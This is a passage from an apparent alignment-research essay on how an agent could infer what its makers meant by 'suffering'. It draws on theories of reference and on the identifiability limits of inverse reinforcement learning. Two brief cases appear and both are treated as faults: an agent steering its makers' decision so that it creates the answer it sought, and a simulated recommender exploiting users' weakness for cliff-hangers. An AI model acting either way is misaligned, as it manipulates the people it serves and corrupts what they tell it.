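So the doubt about "water" was empirical, but studying what speakers were thinking would not have removed it, since the two men were thinking the same thing. The relevant fact was which liquid they had around them. Putnam also says he can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because he relies on other people who can. An agent that wants to know what its makers meant may therefore have to study the things they pointed at and the experts they trusted, as well as the makers themselves.

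Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, finds Twin Earth baffling because there are few chemical elements and water has so many measurable properties that nothing except H₂O could share them all. Norton doubts that a story about an impossible substance, XYZ, can teach us how words work in the real world. This is a fair complaint about XYZ, but even without XYZ, it seems plausible that Londoners in 1750 were already talking about H₂O.

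"Suffering" might work in the same way as "water". The agent's makers in effect pointed at injured mammals and meant "whatever state is the same as this one". But all those mammals had both damage signalling and the distress state, so we have to ask in what respect another state must be the same to count as suffering. Norton mentions a version of this difficulty, the "qua" problem. Someone who points at a cat and says "cat" could be naming cats, furry things or living things. Chemists found one deep similarity between samples of water, and people accepted it as the one that mattered, but biologists have found two between injured mammals.

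Sometimes a word turns out to name nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought was released when things burned. In 1774, Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he called "dephlogisticated air", because he thought it contained no phlogiston. Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that Priestley succeeded in referring to oxygen although his description of it was false. He had isolated the gas, and his method still produces oxygen today. His actions were therefore a better guide to what he was talking about than his beliefs were.

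Putnam later proposed a test based on speakers' dispositions instead. If speakers would have accepted a reasonable correction to their description, we should count them as having referred to whatever fits the corrected version. Niels Bohr's early description of electrons was wrong, but he would have accepted a correction, and later did. Hao objects that Putnam gives no clear way to tell a reasonable correction from an unreasonable one. That gap is serious for the fish agent, because its makers might accept "you meant the distress state" from one person and "you meant damage signalling" from another, and each correction would sound reasonable.

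The history of jade is messier. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, Spanish conquistadors named a stone that people in Mesoamerica wore to cure colic *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin". A French misprint turned this into *le jade*. Europeans later forgot the stone and applied its name to carvings that arrived from China. In 1780, the geologist A. G. Werner described the traditional Chinese carving material and labelled it nephrite. After Augustin Damour's chemical analysis in 1863, gemologists had a second name, jadeite, for a different mineral also called jade.

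Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that earlier usage of the word "jade" left open whether a stone with a different composition would count, and that people settled the question by a decision that could have gone the other way. Putnam's use of jade as an example of a word that turned out to apply to two minerals suggests instead that chemists discovered what the word had covered all along.

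The dates give him some support. Jadeite came to China from Burma only after 1784, according to Barnes (2018), so most of the people who ever used the Chinese word *yu*, which translators render as "jade", had never seen any. *Chinese Jade*, an article on a gemologist's website, reports that the Chinese understood that the Burmese material was different from their traditional jade, and named its vivid green variety *feicui*, after the kingfisher. But Barnes also explains that *yu* traditionally meant beautiful stones worth making into ritual objects and ornaments, and that the name has covered many other rocks and minerals. If that is what the word meant, the Burmese stone was *yu* when it arrived, and nobody had to decide whether it counted. We would need to know more about early usage to choose between these accounts, so even here there are facts worth looking for.

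People are still deciding how to use the word. In *From Fei Cui to Jadeite and Back*, the gem-testing laboratory Lotus Gemology explains that the stone sold outside China as jadeite is a rock with three main mineral components. The laboratory stopped using the name "jadeite" on 1 July 2023 and now writes "fei cui" on its reports. It considers this scientifically more correct, but it could not have determined which name to use by testing the stone.

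If "suffering" is like "jade" as LaPorte understands it, the makers' past thoughts and words do not contain an answer. The agent could still ask the makers to decide, but their decision would create the answer. If the agent could influence that decision, it would have the fault Armstrong warned about, where asking a question makes one answer right instead of showing which was already right.

The word "mass" raises a different possibility. In Newton's physics, the mass of a body does not depend on how fast it is moving, and multiplying it by the body's velocity gives the body's momentum. In Einstein's special relativity, no single quantity has both of these properties. Rest mass, m₀, is the same at every speed, but m₀v is not the momentum. Relativistic mass,

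m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

does give the momentum when multiplied by v, but it increases with speed. (Here v is the speed of the body and c is the speed of light.) At 60% of the speed of light, a body's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its rest mass. At 30 kilometres per second, which is roughly how fast the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. Newtonians never had any reason to tell them apart.

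In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Field asked whether Newtonians used "mass" to refer to rest mass or relativistic mass. Each candidate makes one of their central beliefs about mass true and another false. Nothing in how they used the word shows that one of these beliefs mattered more to its meaning than the other, so we have no grounds for choosing between the two quantities. It is also hard to accept that the word referred to nothing, because then a Newtonian who said that the Sun has more mass than the Earth would not have said anything true. Field concluded that "mass" partially referred to each quantity. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) notes that this claim is less sweeping than Quine's view that there is no fact about what the parts of any sentence refer to.

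A sentence containing a word of this kind is true if it is true on both interpretations, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

| What a Newtonian might say | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True | True |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False | Neither |
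| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed, and momentum is mass times velocity | False | False | False |

The last row shows that a claim can still be false under partial reference. A Newtonian who asserts both beliefs together is wrong, even though neither belief is false by itself.

In his later paper, Field argues in the same way about "heavier than" as people used it before Newton. They did not distinguish mass from weight, and they spoke almost entirely about things on the Earth's surface, where an object with more mass also weighs more. But a three-kilogram stone on the Moon has more mass than a one-kilogram stone on the Earth and weighs only about half as much. Field thinks there is no fact about which stone is heavier in the old sense of the word. Newton in effect discovered that "heavier" was indeterminate, and Einstein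 discovered the same about the concept of mass that Newton had used to make it more precise. Later physicists may also find distinctions that our own words fail to make.

The usual reply is that Newtonian mass was rest mass all along. Physicists today generally mean rest mass when they say "mass", and treat relativistic mass as little more than another name for energy. On this view, Newtonians would have been right about what mass is but slightly wrong about momentum.

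Norton offers a general reason why a word can still refer to the right thing despite errors like this one. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5 grams. We conclude that there are ten coins, because the extra gram can't be a fifth of a coin. In the same way, a slightly mistaken description can still pick out the right quantity if no other quantity fits it better. Newton's physics and Einstein's assign the Moon the same mass, apart from negligible errors, and Norton thinks this is enough to make them about the same property.

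This is a good argument that the meaning of "mass" did not have to change when physics did. It is a weaker argument that "mass" meant rest mass, because relativistic mass fits the measurements just as well at the Moon's speed. To extend the argument from the ten coins to rest mass, we need a reason to rule out relativistic mass. Modern physicists' preference for rest mass shows which concept is more useful now, but Newtonians could not have known about that preference.

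Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, suggests shortening such lists by letting an old term refer only to something we can specify within the range of conditions in which the old theory was accurate. When Galileo wrote about the heaviness of falling bodies, for example, he was not referring to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, because they are far outside that range. The method is less helpful when two candidates are both within the range. Rest mass and relativistic mass both exist at low speeds, and mammals have both damage signalling and the distress state.

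### Three tests to apply before waiting

We can classify these historical cases partly because we know what the science eventually found. An agent deciding whether to wait doesn't yet know what the evidence in its own case will show, but it can still apply some tests.

The agent can first try to name an observation and say how probable it would be under each reading. If the makers' files are more likely to mention misery under reading 2 than under reading 1, searching them could be worth the delay. If the agent can think only of brain scans of trout, which would look the same whichever reading were correct, it has found no evidence to wait for.

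People in 1750 would have failed this test, because they didn't have the chemistry to describe an observation that would distinguish H₂O from XYZ. Their doubt would still have been empirical. Putnam estimates that scientists would have taken about fifty years to discover the difference. So an agent that cannot think of a relevant observation may just not know enough yet.

The test can also mislead in the other direction. The agent could survey ten thousand people about whether a fish with damage signalling and no distress state is suffering, and it could easily say what results it would expect under each reading. According to Chalmers, such a survey can settle how people use a word, but little else depends on the answer unless we care about the word itself. He allows that we sometimes should, since whether someone has broken a law or kept a promise can depend on what a word means. An agent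 carrying out an instruction is arguably in the same position, in which case the survey is relevant. Someone who simply wants to do right by fish has much less reason to care about the survey.

The agent can also imagine two agents that share every observation either could ever make, and ask whether they would still disagree about the interpretation. If they would, waiting for more observations will not settle the disagreement.

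They could still be disagreeing about something real, however. Field gives an example from physics. Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no measurement could reveal whether certain distant events happened at the same time in an absolute sense, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about this and Einstein didn't. Their disagreement was serious, and the physicist John Bell later proposed reviving Lorentz's theory to make better sense of quantum mechanics. Similarly, few people would deny that the inside of a black hole has details, even though some of them may be impossible to learn from outside.

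This failure is harmless for an agent that only wants to know whether to wait, since a fact it can never observe cannot improve its choice. The test is less useful to an agent that also wants to know whether to keep thinking. Two agents with the same observations could disagree because the question is indeterminate or because one of them has made a mistake. Imagining that both agents reason perfectly would rule out mistakes, but the real agent would then need to know where perfect reasoning leads, and if it knew that, it would have no conceptual doubt to classify.

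A third test, from Chalmers, is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. He begins with a puzzle from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, always facing him. The puzzle is whether the man goes round the squirrel. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is never behind it. Once everyone agrees on that, they have nothing left to argue about if they stop using the words "go round". In other cases the ban exposes a real disagreement. Two people who argue about whether free will is possible in a world where earlier events determine everything may find, without the phrase "free will", that they disagree about whether anyone in such a world deserves blame.

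When people argue about what something is, Chalmers recommends replacing the disputed word with numbered versions of it. For the fish agent, suffering₁ can be damage signalling and suffering₂ can be the distress state. Two people who have been arguing about an injured trout may now agree that it has suffering₁ and not suffering₂. If they also agree about how much each matters and what to do about it, their argument was only about a word. More likely, they disagree about whether suffering₁ is worth preventing, and they can now argue about that directly instead of about the definition of "suffering".

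But suppose we also ban "worth", "bad" and "ought". The two people agree on all the facts about the trout's nerves and have no words left to state their disagreement. The rule that worked for the squirrel would now count their dispute as verbal, but Chalmers thinks that would be a mistake, because some concepts are so basic that we cannot explain a disagreement about them in simpler terms. He calls such disagreements "bedrock" disputes. Besides "ought", his examples include "conscious". People who disagree about whether mice are conscious can ask instead whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but each version uses the same concept.

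Daniel Dennett rejected this exception. He argued that once we have settled what a creature can detect, report and do, any further question about its consciousness is empty. So when two people cannot restate their dispute without the disputed word, Chalmers may see a deep disagreement where Dennett sees none, and the test does not show who is right. Chalmers does think bedrock disputes are rare. For example, if two people know everything else about an object and still disagree about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". "Suffering" is probably not a bedrock concept, but it is closely related to both consciousness and "ought".

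The tests give the following results for the cases so far.

| Question | Can anyone name a telling observation in advance? | Would agents who share every observation still disagree? | What is left to dispute without the word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1750, is XYZ water? | No | No, if Putnam is right | What the two liquids are made of |
| Is the Burmese stone jade? | Only about usage | Perhaps | Nothing, unless a price or a law depends on the name |
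| Did Newtonians mean rest mass by "mass"? | Only about usage | Yes, if Field is right | Nothing about physics |
| Do injured trout have the distress state? | Yes | No | The whole question, which doesn't use the word "suffering" |
| Does damage signalling alone count as suffering? | Only about the makers and how people use the word | Perhaps | Whether anything is felt, and whether we ought to prevent it |

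The agent can classify its doubt about the distress state with some confidence, but its doubt about which reading of "suffering" is correct could be any of the three kinds. It is a doubt about facts if the makers had one property in mind, as the Londoners of 1750 had one liquid around them. It is a doubt about concepts if there is a decisive argument that the agent has not thought of. It is a doubt with no answer if "suffering" partially referred to both properties, like Field's "mass".

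### When the agent cannot tell which kind of doubt it has

The agent can put a probability on its doubt being the kind that waiting would remove. Call this probability r. With probability r, waiting will bring a perfect signal about which reading is correct. Otherwise it will bring only noise, which points to one reading or the other like the toss of a coin. The odds on the two readings, the values of the programmes and the loss of 1 from waiting are the same as before. (The agent might also use the delay to think, but we can leave that out here.)

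Suppose first that the agent will be able to tell afterwards whether it received a signal or noise. If it was a signal, the agent chooses the matching programme and gets 10. If it was noise, the agent ignores it and chooses C, which is worth 6. Before subtracting the loss from waiting, it can expect

10r + 6(1 − r) = 6 + 4r.

After the loss, that becomes 5 + 4r. Choosing C now is worth 6, so waiting is better only when r is greater than 1/4.

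Now suppose the agent won't be able to tell. The result it sees is correct with probability r because it was a signal, and with probability (1 − r)/2 because it was noise that happened to be right. Its overall accuracy is therefore

q = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2.

If the agent follows the result, it can expect 10q, which is 5 + 5r. The loss from waiting reduces this to 4 + 5r, which is more than 6 only when r is greater than 0.4.

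The agent would do even better if it could find out before waiting which kind of doubt it had. It would then wait only when a signal was coming, and could expect 9r + 6(1 − r) = 6 + 3r. The table shows how much the agent gains or loses in each case compared with choosing C now.

| r | Finds out before waiting | Waits and can tell afterwards | Waits and cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 |
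| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With r = 0.3, an agent that can recognise noise should wait, and one that can't should go ahead with C, even though both have the same doubts about their goal and the same chance of learning the answer. An agent that could classify its doubt in advance would gain 0.9, which is 0.7 more than the better of these two can expect. So a test of the kind described above could be worth running even if it gave no evidence about which reading was correct, though it would be worth less than 0.7 if it were sometimes wrong.

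Whether the agent can recognise noise depends on where it looks. If it searches the makers' files and finds nothing, it knows that it has learned nothing. Interviews are riskier, because a maker who never thought about fish will probably still answer if pressed, and the answer may sound just like a memory of what the maker intended. The agent could ask again a month later in different words, and if the answer changes, it should suspect noise.

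The threshold of 0.4, unlike the threshold of 1/4, also assumes that one of the readings is correct even when the agent receives noise. An agent that can recognise noise chooses C, which is worth 6 under both readings. An agent that can't will sometimes follow the noise and choose A or B. We counted that as worth 5 on average, because each reading had an even chance of being correct. But if the agent received noise because the question is indeterminate, neither reading is correct, and it is unclear what the 5 means.

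## What an agent's behaviour and inner signals reveal about its values

An agent that can't find a record of what its makers meant could look at what they did. Suppose one of the fish agent's makers was a vet who treated injured laboratory mice with one of two drugs. A nerve block stopped the damage signals but did not end distress that had already begun. A calming drug ended the distress but left the nerves signalling. The vet gave the calming drug 73% of the time, according to records the agent did not have when it learned what suffering was. She could relieve only one of the two conditions and usually chose to relieve the distress, which looks like evidence for reading 2.

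Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. It uses an agent's behaviour to infer a reward function, which gives a number for how good each action is in each situation. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total reward. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One project they describe used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

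### What behaviour leaves open

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reasons why many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. One reason is that rescaling a reward function, like rescaling a utility function, doesn't change behaviour. They call this representational ambiguity and regard it as superficial. It still matters to an agent that averages over two readings, as the fish agent does. Amin and Singh also include constant reward functions in this category. If the vet had a constant reward function, she would care about nothing and every choice would be equally good, so no experiment can rule this out.

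Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in the environment we observed but different behaviour optimal in others. An experimenter can remove this ambiguity by changing the environment. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose environments freely needs only a small number of them to do so.

Both kinds of ambiguity remain even if we know that the person chooses well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann added a third, which is ambiguity about her planner, the process that turns her goals into behaviour. Observing her in more environments does not necessarily remove this third kind.

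### What a second environment adds

The most useful positive results assume that people choose better options more often, in a particular way:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the vet takes action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total value she expects from it, now and later. The number λ measures how noisy her choices are. If λ is 1, choosing the calming drug 73% of the time means its Q is higher by 1.

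Economists attribute the noise in an agent's choices to private reasons that vary from one occasion to the next, while computer scientists often treat it as a preference for varied behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two accounts can predict exactly the same choices, in which case no record of choices could show which is true.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a person's behaviour in a single environment. They are all the functions of the form

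r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, and γ is the weight the person gives to the next period compared with this one. The function v represents how good each situation is to be in. It can be any function of the situation, and behaviour in one environment gives no direct information about it. This is because a reward function for n situations and k actions contains nk numbers, but behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves one number missing for each situation. The terms containing v are called a shaping term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions.

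Setting v to zero gives a reward function that is just the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. Rawat and Rust point out that this function fits her behaviour perfectly but can make false predictions when the environment changes.

In the vet's case, suppose mice that get the calming drug go back to their cages sooner, so she can go home earlier. The difference of 1 might come from what the drugs do for the mouse, from when she gets home, or from both. Now suppose she moves to a laboratory where mice go back at the same time whichever drug they get. If she still chooses the calming drug 73% of the time, the whole difference comes from what it does for the mouse. If she drops to 50%, she preferred it only because it got her home earlier. If she drops to 62%, each reason accounts for half the difference.

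Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if we observe the same reward function at work in two different environments where actions have varied enough effects, then either no reward function fits both or only one does, up to the addition of a constant. If none fits, one of the assumptions was false. Observing two people who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates can also identify that function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for doing so with two observed experts and with three.

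Cao and colleagues recover the size of the vet's preference as well as its direction. Amin and Singh recover only the direction, because they assume that people always choose the best option. A vet who always chose the same drug would reveal which drug she preferred but not by how much. However, calculating the size requires knowing λ. If λ were 2, the same 73% would mean a difference of 2.

The other assumptions are at least as demanding. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people are right about the probable results of their actions. If the vet wrongly believed that nerve blocks caused lasting harm, she would avoid them, and we would conclude that she cared less about damage signals than she does. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that inferred beliefs instead of values. The researchers could assume that servers wanted to win the game,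 so they used the choice of where to serve to infer what the servers believed about their chances.

People may also still be learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that such a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, we can learn which option is best for them but not how the others compare. Under this assumption, for any method of estimating the full reward function, there is a learner for whom its errors never shrink to zero. If we assume instead that the person's choices come to follow the formula above, we can recover the rewards by counting how often they choose each option. Recovering the rewards therefore depends on the stronger assumption about the learner, which a longer record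 of choices would not replace.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the observer does not know how the person chooses. A planner p represents the person's way of choosing, including all their skill, biases and bad habits. It takes a reward function R and produces behaviour π, written p(R) = π. The theorem is that for any reward function R and any behaviour π, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is that p can ignore its reward function and always produce π.

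To reduce the vet's case to one choice, suppose she always gives the calming drug. At least three explanations fit.

| Reward for calming drug | Reward for nerve block | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest reward | Gives the calming drug |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest reward | Gives the calming drug |
| 0 | 0 | Gives the calming drug out of habit, whatever the rewards | Gives the calming drug |

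In the first row, she likes giving the calming drug and seeks it out. In the second, she dislikes it and chooses badly. In the third, she is indifferent. Only the first row supports reading 2.

Moving her to another laboratory does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Looking for regret over a bad choice does not help either, because she would show it in what she says and does, which is already part of her behaviour. A planner that picks the wrong drug can also make her say the wrong things about it.

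An agent that tries to help could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever the agent does, under some reward function it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Every reward function fits the vet's behaviour, so observing her cannot rule that one out.

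### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists constantly face data that fit endless explanations, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this preference doesn't work for inferring an agent's values. Their measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing.

If a planner and a reward function together produce the vet's behaviour, then adding one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a complete description of what she does. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than her behaviour. All three pairs in the table are close to that limit, because each needs only a few lines added to a program for her behaviour. Those lines specify that she would do this whatever the rewards, or that she gets 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else, or the reverse of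 that. These explanations are among the simplest available for anyone's behaviour.

A realistic explanation would probably be more complex, because it would have to specify how far each choice reflects what the vet wants and how far it reflects a bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to quantify effects like this. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and with the fact that people have long tried and failed to find a simple method of separating goals from mistakes. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity will favour the explanations in the table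 over the true one.

It is also hard to use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite, and this difficulty does not depend on the conjecture. The vet may want as little distress as possible and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want as much distress as possible and be exactly as bad at getting it. The first description contains "as little" and the second contains "bad", so neither is obviously shorter.

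These arguments depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic account of the vet is the single character "0" and every other account is enormously long. Switching between two languages changes the measured complexity of anything by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above add at most a small number of bits, c. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, ordinary programming languages can express these steps briefly, and a language that made the realistic account short would need a great deal of human psychology built in.

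The few bits allowed by c can make a large difference. Under a standard preference for simplicity, each additional bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so a difference of 10 bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times as likely as another. Armstrong and Mindermann count such explanations as equally complex if c is 10 or more. A preference for simplicity might therefore strongly favour the vet's real goal over its opposite, or the opposite over the real goal, depending on small details of the language that have nothing to do with what the vet wants.

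Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either, including those that count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other bad pairs to take their place.

### Normative assumptions

To infer the vet's goal, an observer has to assume something about what people want or how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and by definition observation alone cannot establish them. In probabilistic terms, the observer needs a prior over planners, just as the fish agent needed someone to supply P(U | w).

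Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of the assumptions people use to interpret each other's behaviour and values. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Others are about how to settle conflicts within a person, for instance by giving moral values priority over tastes. People rely on so many of these assumptions, often without noticing, that Gorman and Armstrong think nobody could write out a full list.

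We can work out what other people want, and we often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, since the theorem applies to human observers too.

Behaviour can still be evidence of an agent's values. The theorem applies in full only if the observer is willing to accept any planner. Nobody seriously thinks that the vet wants mice to be miserable and fails every time. We can rule that out by assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random, and comparing two laboratories then becomes informative again. It is harder to rule out that the vet acts from habit. The laboratory's protocol may have required the calming drug, and she may have followed it for years without thinking about distress. To test this, the agent could look for a protocol or find out what she did when she worked somewhere without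 one.

Inferring values directly from behaviour can produce badly mistaken conclusions. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video site whose users had tastes, such as a favourite genre, and weaknesses, such as an inability to resist cliff-hangers. A system that knew both, and chose the video each user was most likely to finish, got users to watch to the end 77% of the time. A system that chose the video each user would like best did so 46% of the time. Yet compared with doing something else, users lost about 2.4 points on average with the first system and gained about 3 with the second. An observer who assumed that people watch what they value would have preferred the first system.

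In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss when the evidence and assumptions still leave several reward functions possible. In the fish agent's table, programmes A and B could each be worth 10 less than the best programme, while C could be worth at most 4 less, so the agent would choose C. The agent can therefore choose among the three programmes without completely identifying the makers' reward function.

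### Judgements made with limited attention

The agent could also ask people directly which of two things is worse. Companies that train language models collect comparisons like this in large numbers, and usually assume that a close vote means the options are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines what happens if people don't always notice what matters. In Xing's model, the log odds that someone chooses one option over another are

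η + βΔ.

Δ is how much better that option is, as the person would judge it after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β is how much attention the person gives that difference, and η is a pull towards one option for an unrelated reason, such as its position on the page.

Suppose the agent describes two injured trout, one with the distress state and one without, and asks people which is worse off. They favour the trout with the distress state by 51% to 49%. If η is zero, βΔ is about 0.04. The distress state may hardly matter to people (β = 1, Δ = 0.04). Or it may matter a great deal, but the description was so long and technical that few people understood it (β = 0.01, Δ = 4). Asking another million people would measure 0.04 more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct.

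When attention (β) is low, an analyst needs many more judgements to find out which of two options is better, even if the analyst knows exactly how low it is. If the options differ by δ and the acceptable risk of error is 5%, the analyst needs at least 3.24/(β²δ²) judgements. With δ = 1, that is 4 judgements when β = 1, 324 when β = 0.1, and 32,400 when β = 0.01.

Uneven attention can reverse the order of two options in a ranking inferred from people's choices. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority picks the better option in every pair. But the standard method, which fits one score to each option, ranks B first because B's large majority over C raises its score above A's.

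The comparisons in this example are inconsistent. On the log-odds scale, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C comes to 2.4, but A's lead over C is only 0.4. Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models. After removing ties and pairs with few votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. Inconsistencies around loops made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only sampling noise could cause them (p = 0.008). No single score for each model can fully explain these votes, although the misfit is small. The votes are weaker evidence that attention was the cause, since Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could have the same effect. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

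A second dataset shows how another kind of measurement can help. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true difference every time. Some people were about six times as sensitive to it as others. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The time it took gave 0.035 bits about how much closer. People needed 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Where they looked was informative too. Each extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one full step of real difference. (People may also look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.)

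So the agent might do better to time a few hundred people's answers than to ask a million more people. But response times and eye movements are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them. Timing was informative about the bars because the experimenters could check it against angles they had set. Nobody can set how bad a trout's condition is, so nobody can check in the same way whether slow answers mean that two conditions are almost equally bad. The agent would have to assume that people slow down when judging suffering for the same reasons as when judging angles.

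### Learning one's own values from reward signals

People can feel whether they enjoyed something, which gives them evidence about themselves that an observer of their choices lacks. Wentworth and Lorell, in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, argue that people find out what they value through such feelings. They start from how people talk. Someone may say that they thought they wanted a thing, tried it and found it disappointing, which sounds like correcting a mistaken belief. On their account, a person's values are a structure in the mind that the person knows only partly, and pleasure and disgust are reward signals that people use as evidence about it.

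Their example is eating escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner tries some, enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. The diner then learns that they are ant larvae, pictures squirming insects, feels disgusted and lowers that opinion. On hearing that escamoles are very healthy, the diner raises it again without any new feeling, because the diner already values health. Finally, the diner considers that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust would probably have occurred whether or not escamoles conflicted with the diner's values, so it is poor evidence that they do.

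Suppose the diner starts with a probability of 0.2 that escamoles conflict with their values, and would certainly feel disgust if so. If the diner otherwise had only a 10% chance of feeling disgust, feeling it would raise the probability to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.71. If the aversion to insects makes that chance 90%, the probability rises only to about 0.22, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

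It also lets Wentworth and Lorell answer the objection that people often reject things that feel rewarding. A smoker can enjoy every cigarette and still not value smoking. On their account, the smoker has explained the pleasure away as an effect of nicotine. Wentworth and Lorell never claimed that values are the same as reward signals, or as what people say or choose.

But the answer depends on knowing which signals to explain away. A second diner with the same tastes and the same disgust might conclude that the disgust reveals a real value, such as keeping the body clean, and that the calm reflection afterwards was a rationalisation. Both diners can update correctly, but they differ over how likely disgust would be if escamoles did not conflict with their values. To answer that, they must already know which of their reactions belong to their values. More meals would give them more signals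 to disagree about. The first diner's rule of relying on what they endorse on reflection is sensible, but it replaces a normative assumption about choices with one about feelings.

Given such an assumption, feelings can still be very informative. If both diners agree that enjoying a taste is good evidence, eating escamoles can teach each of them something they couldn't learn by watching other people eat. If Wentworth and Lorell are right that values are a structure in the mind, what a person values is a fact about that person. Learning that fact would not show that anyone ought to have those values. But an agent that only wants to know what its makers meant could use it, unless people partly make up their values as they go along.

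### Reading the mechanism directly

If values are a structure in the mind, perhaps the agent could look for that structure in its makers' brains. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version of this idea in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

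Suppose we can read the program Alice's mind is running. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if the chance is below one half. We can learn which goal she has by reading the program, even if we have seen nothing else she does. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about what observers can infer from behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

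However, we could read Alice's goal only because the program had a variable named "chance of winning". If we rename that variable "chance of losing", the first program seems to belong to someone who wants to lose. Neurons don't have names, so anyone reading a brain has to work out what each pattern of activity stands for.

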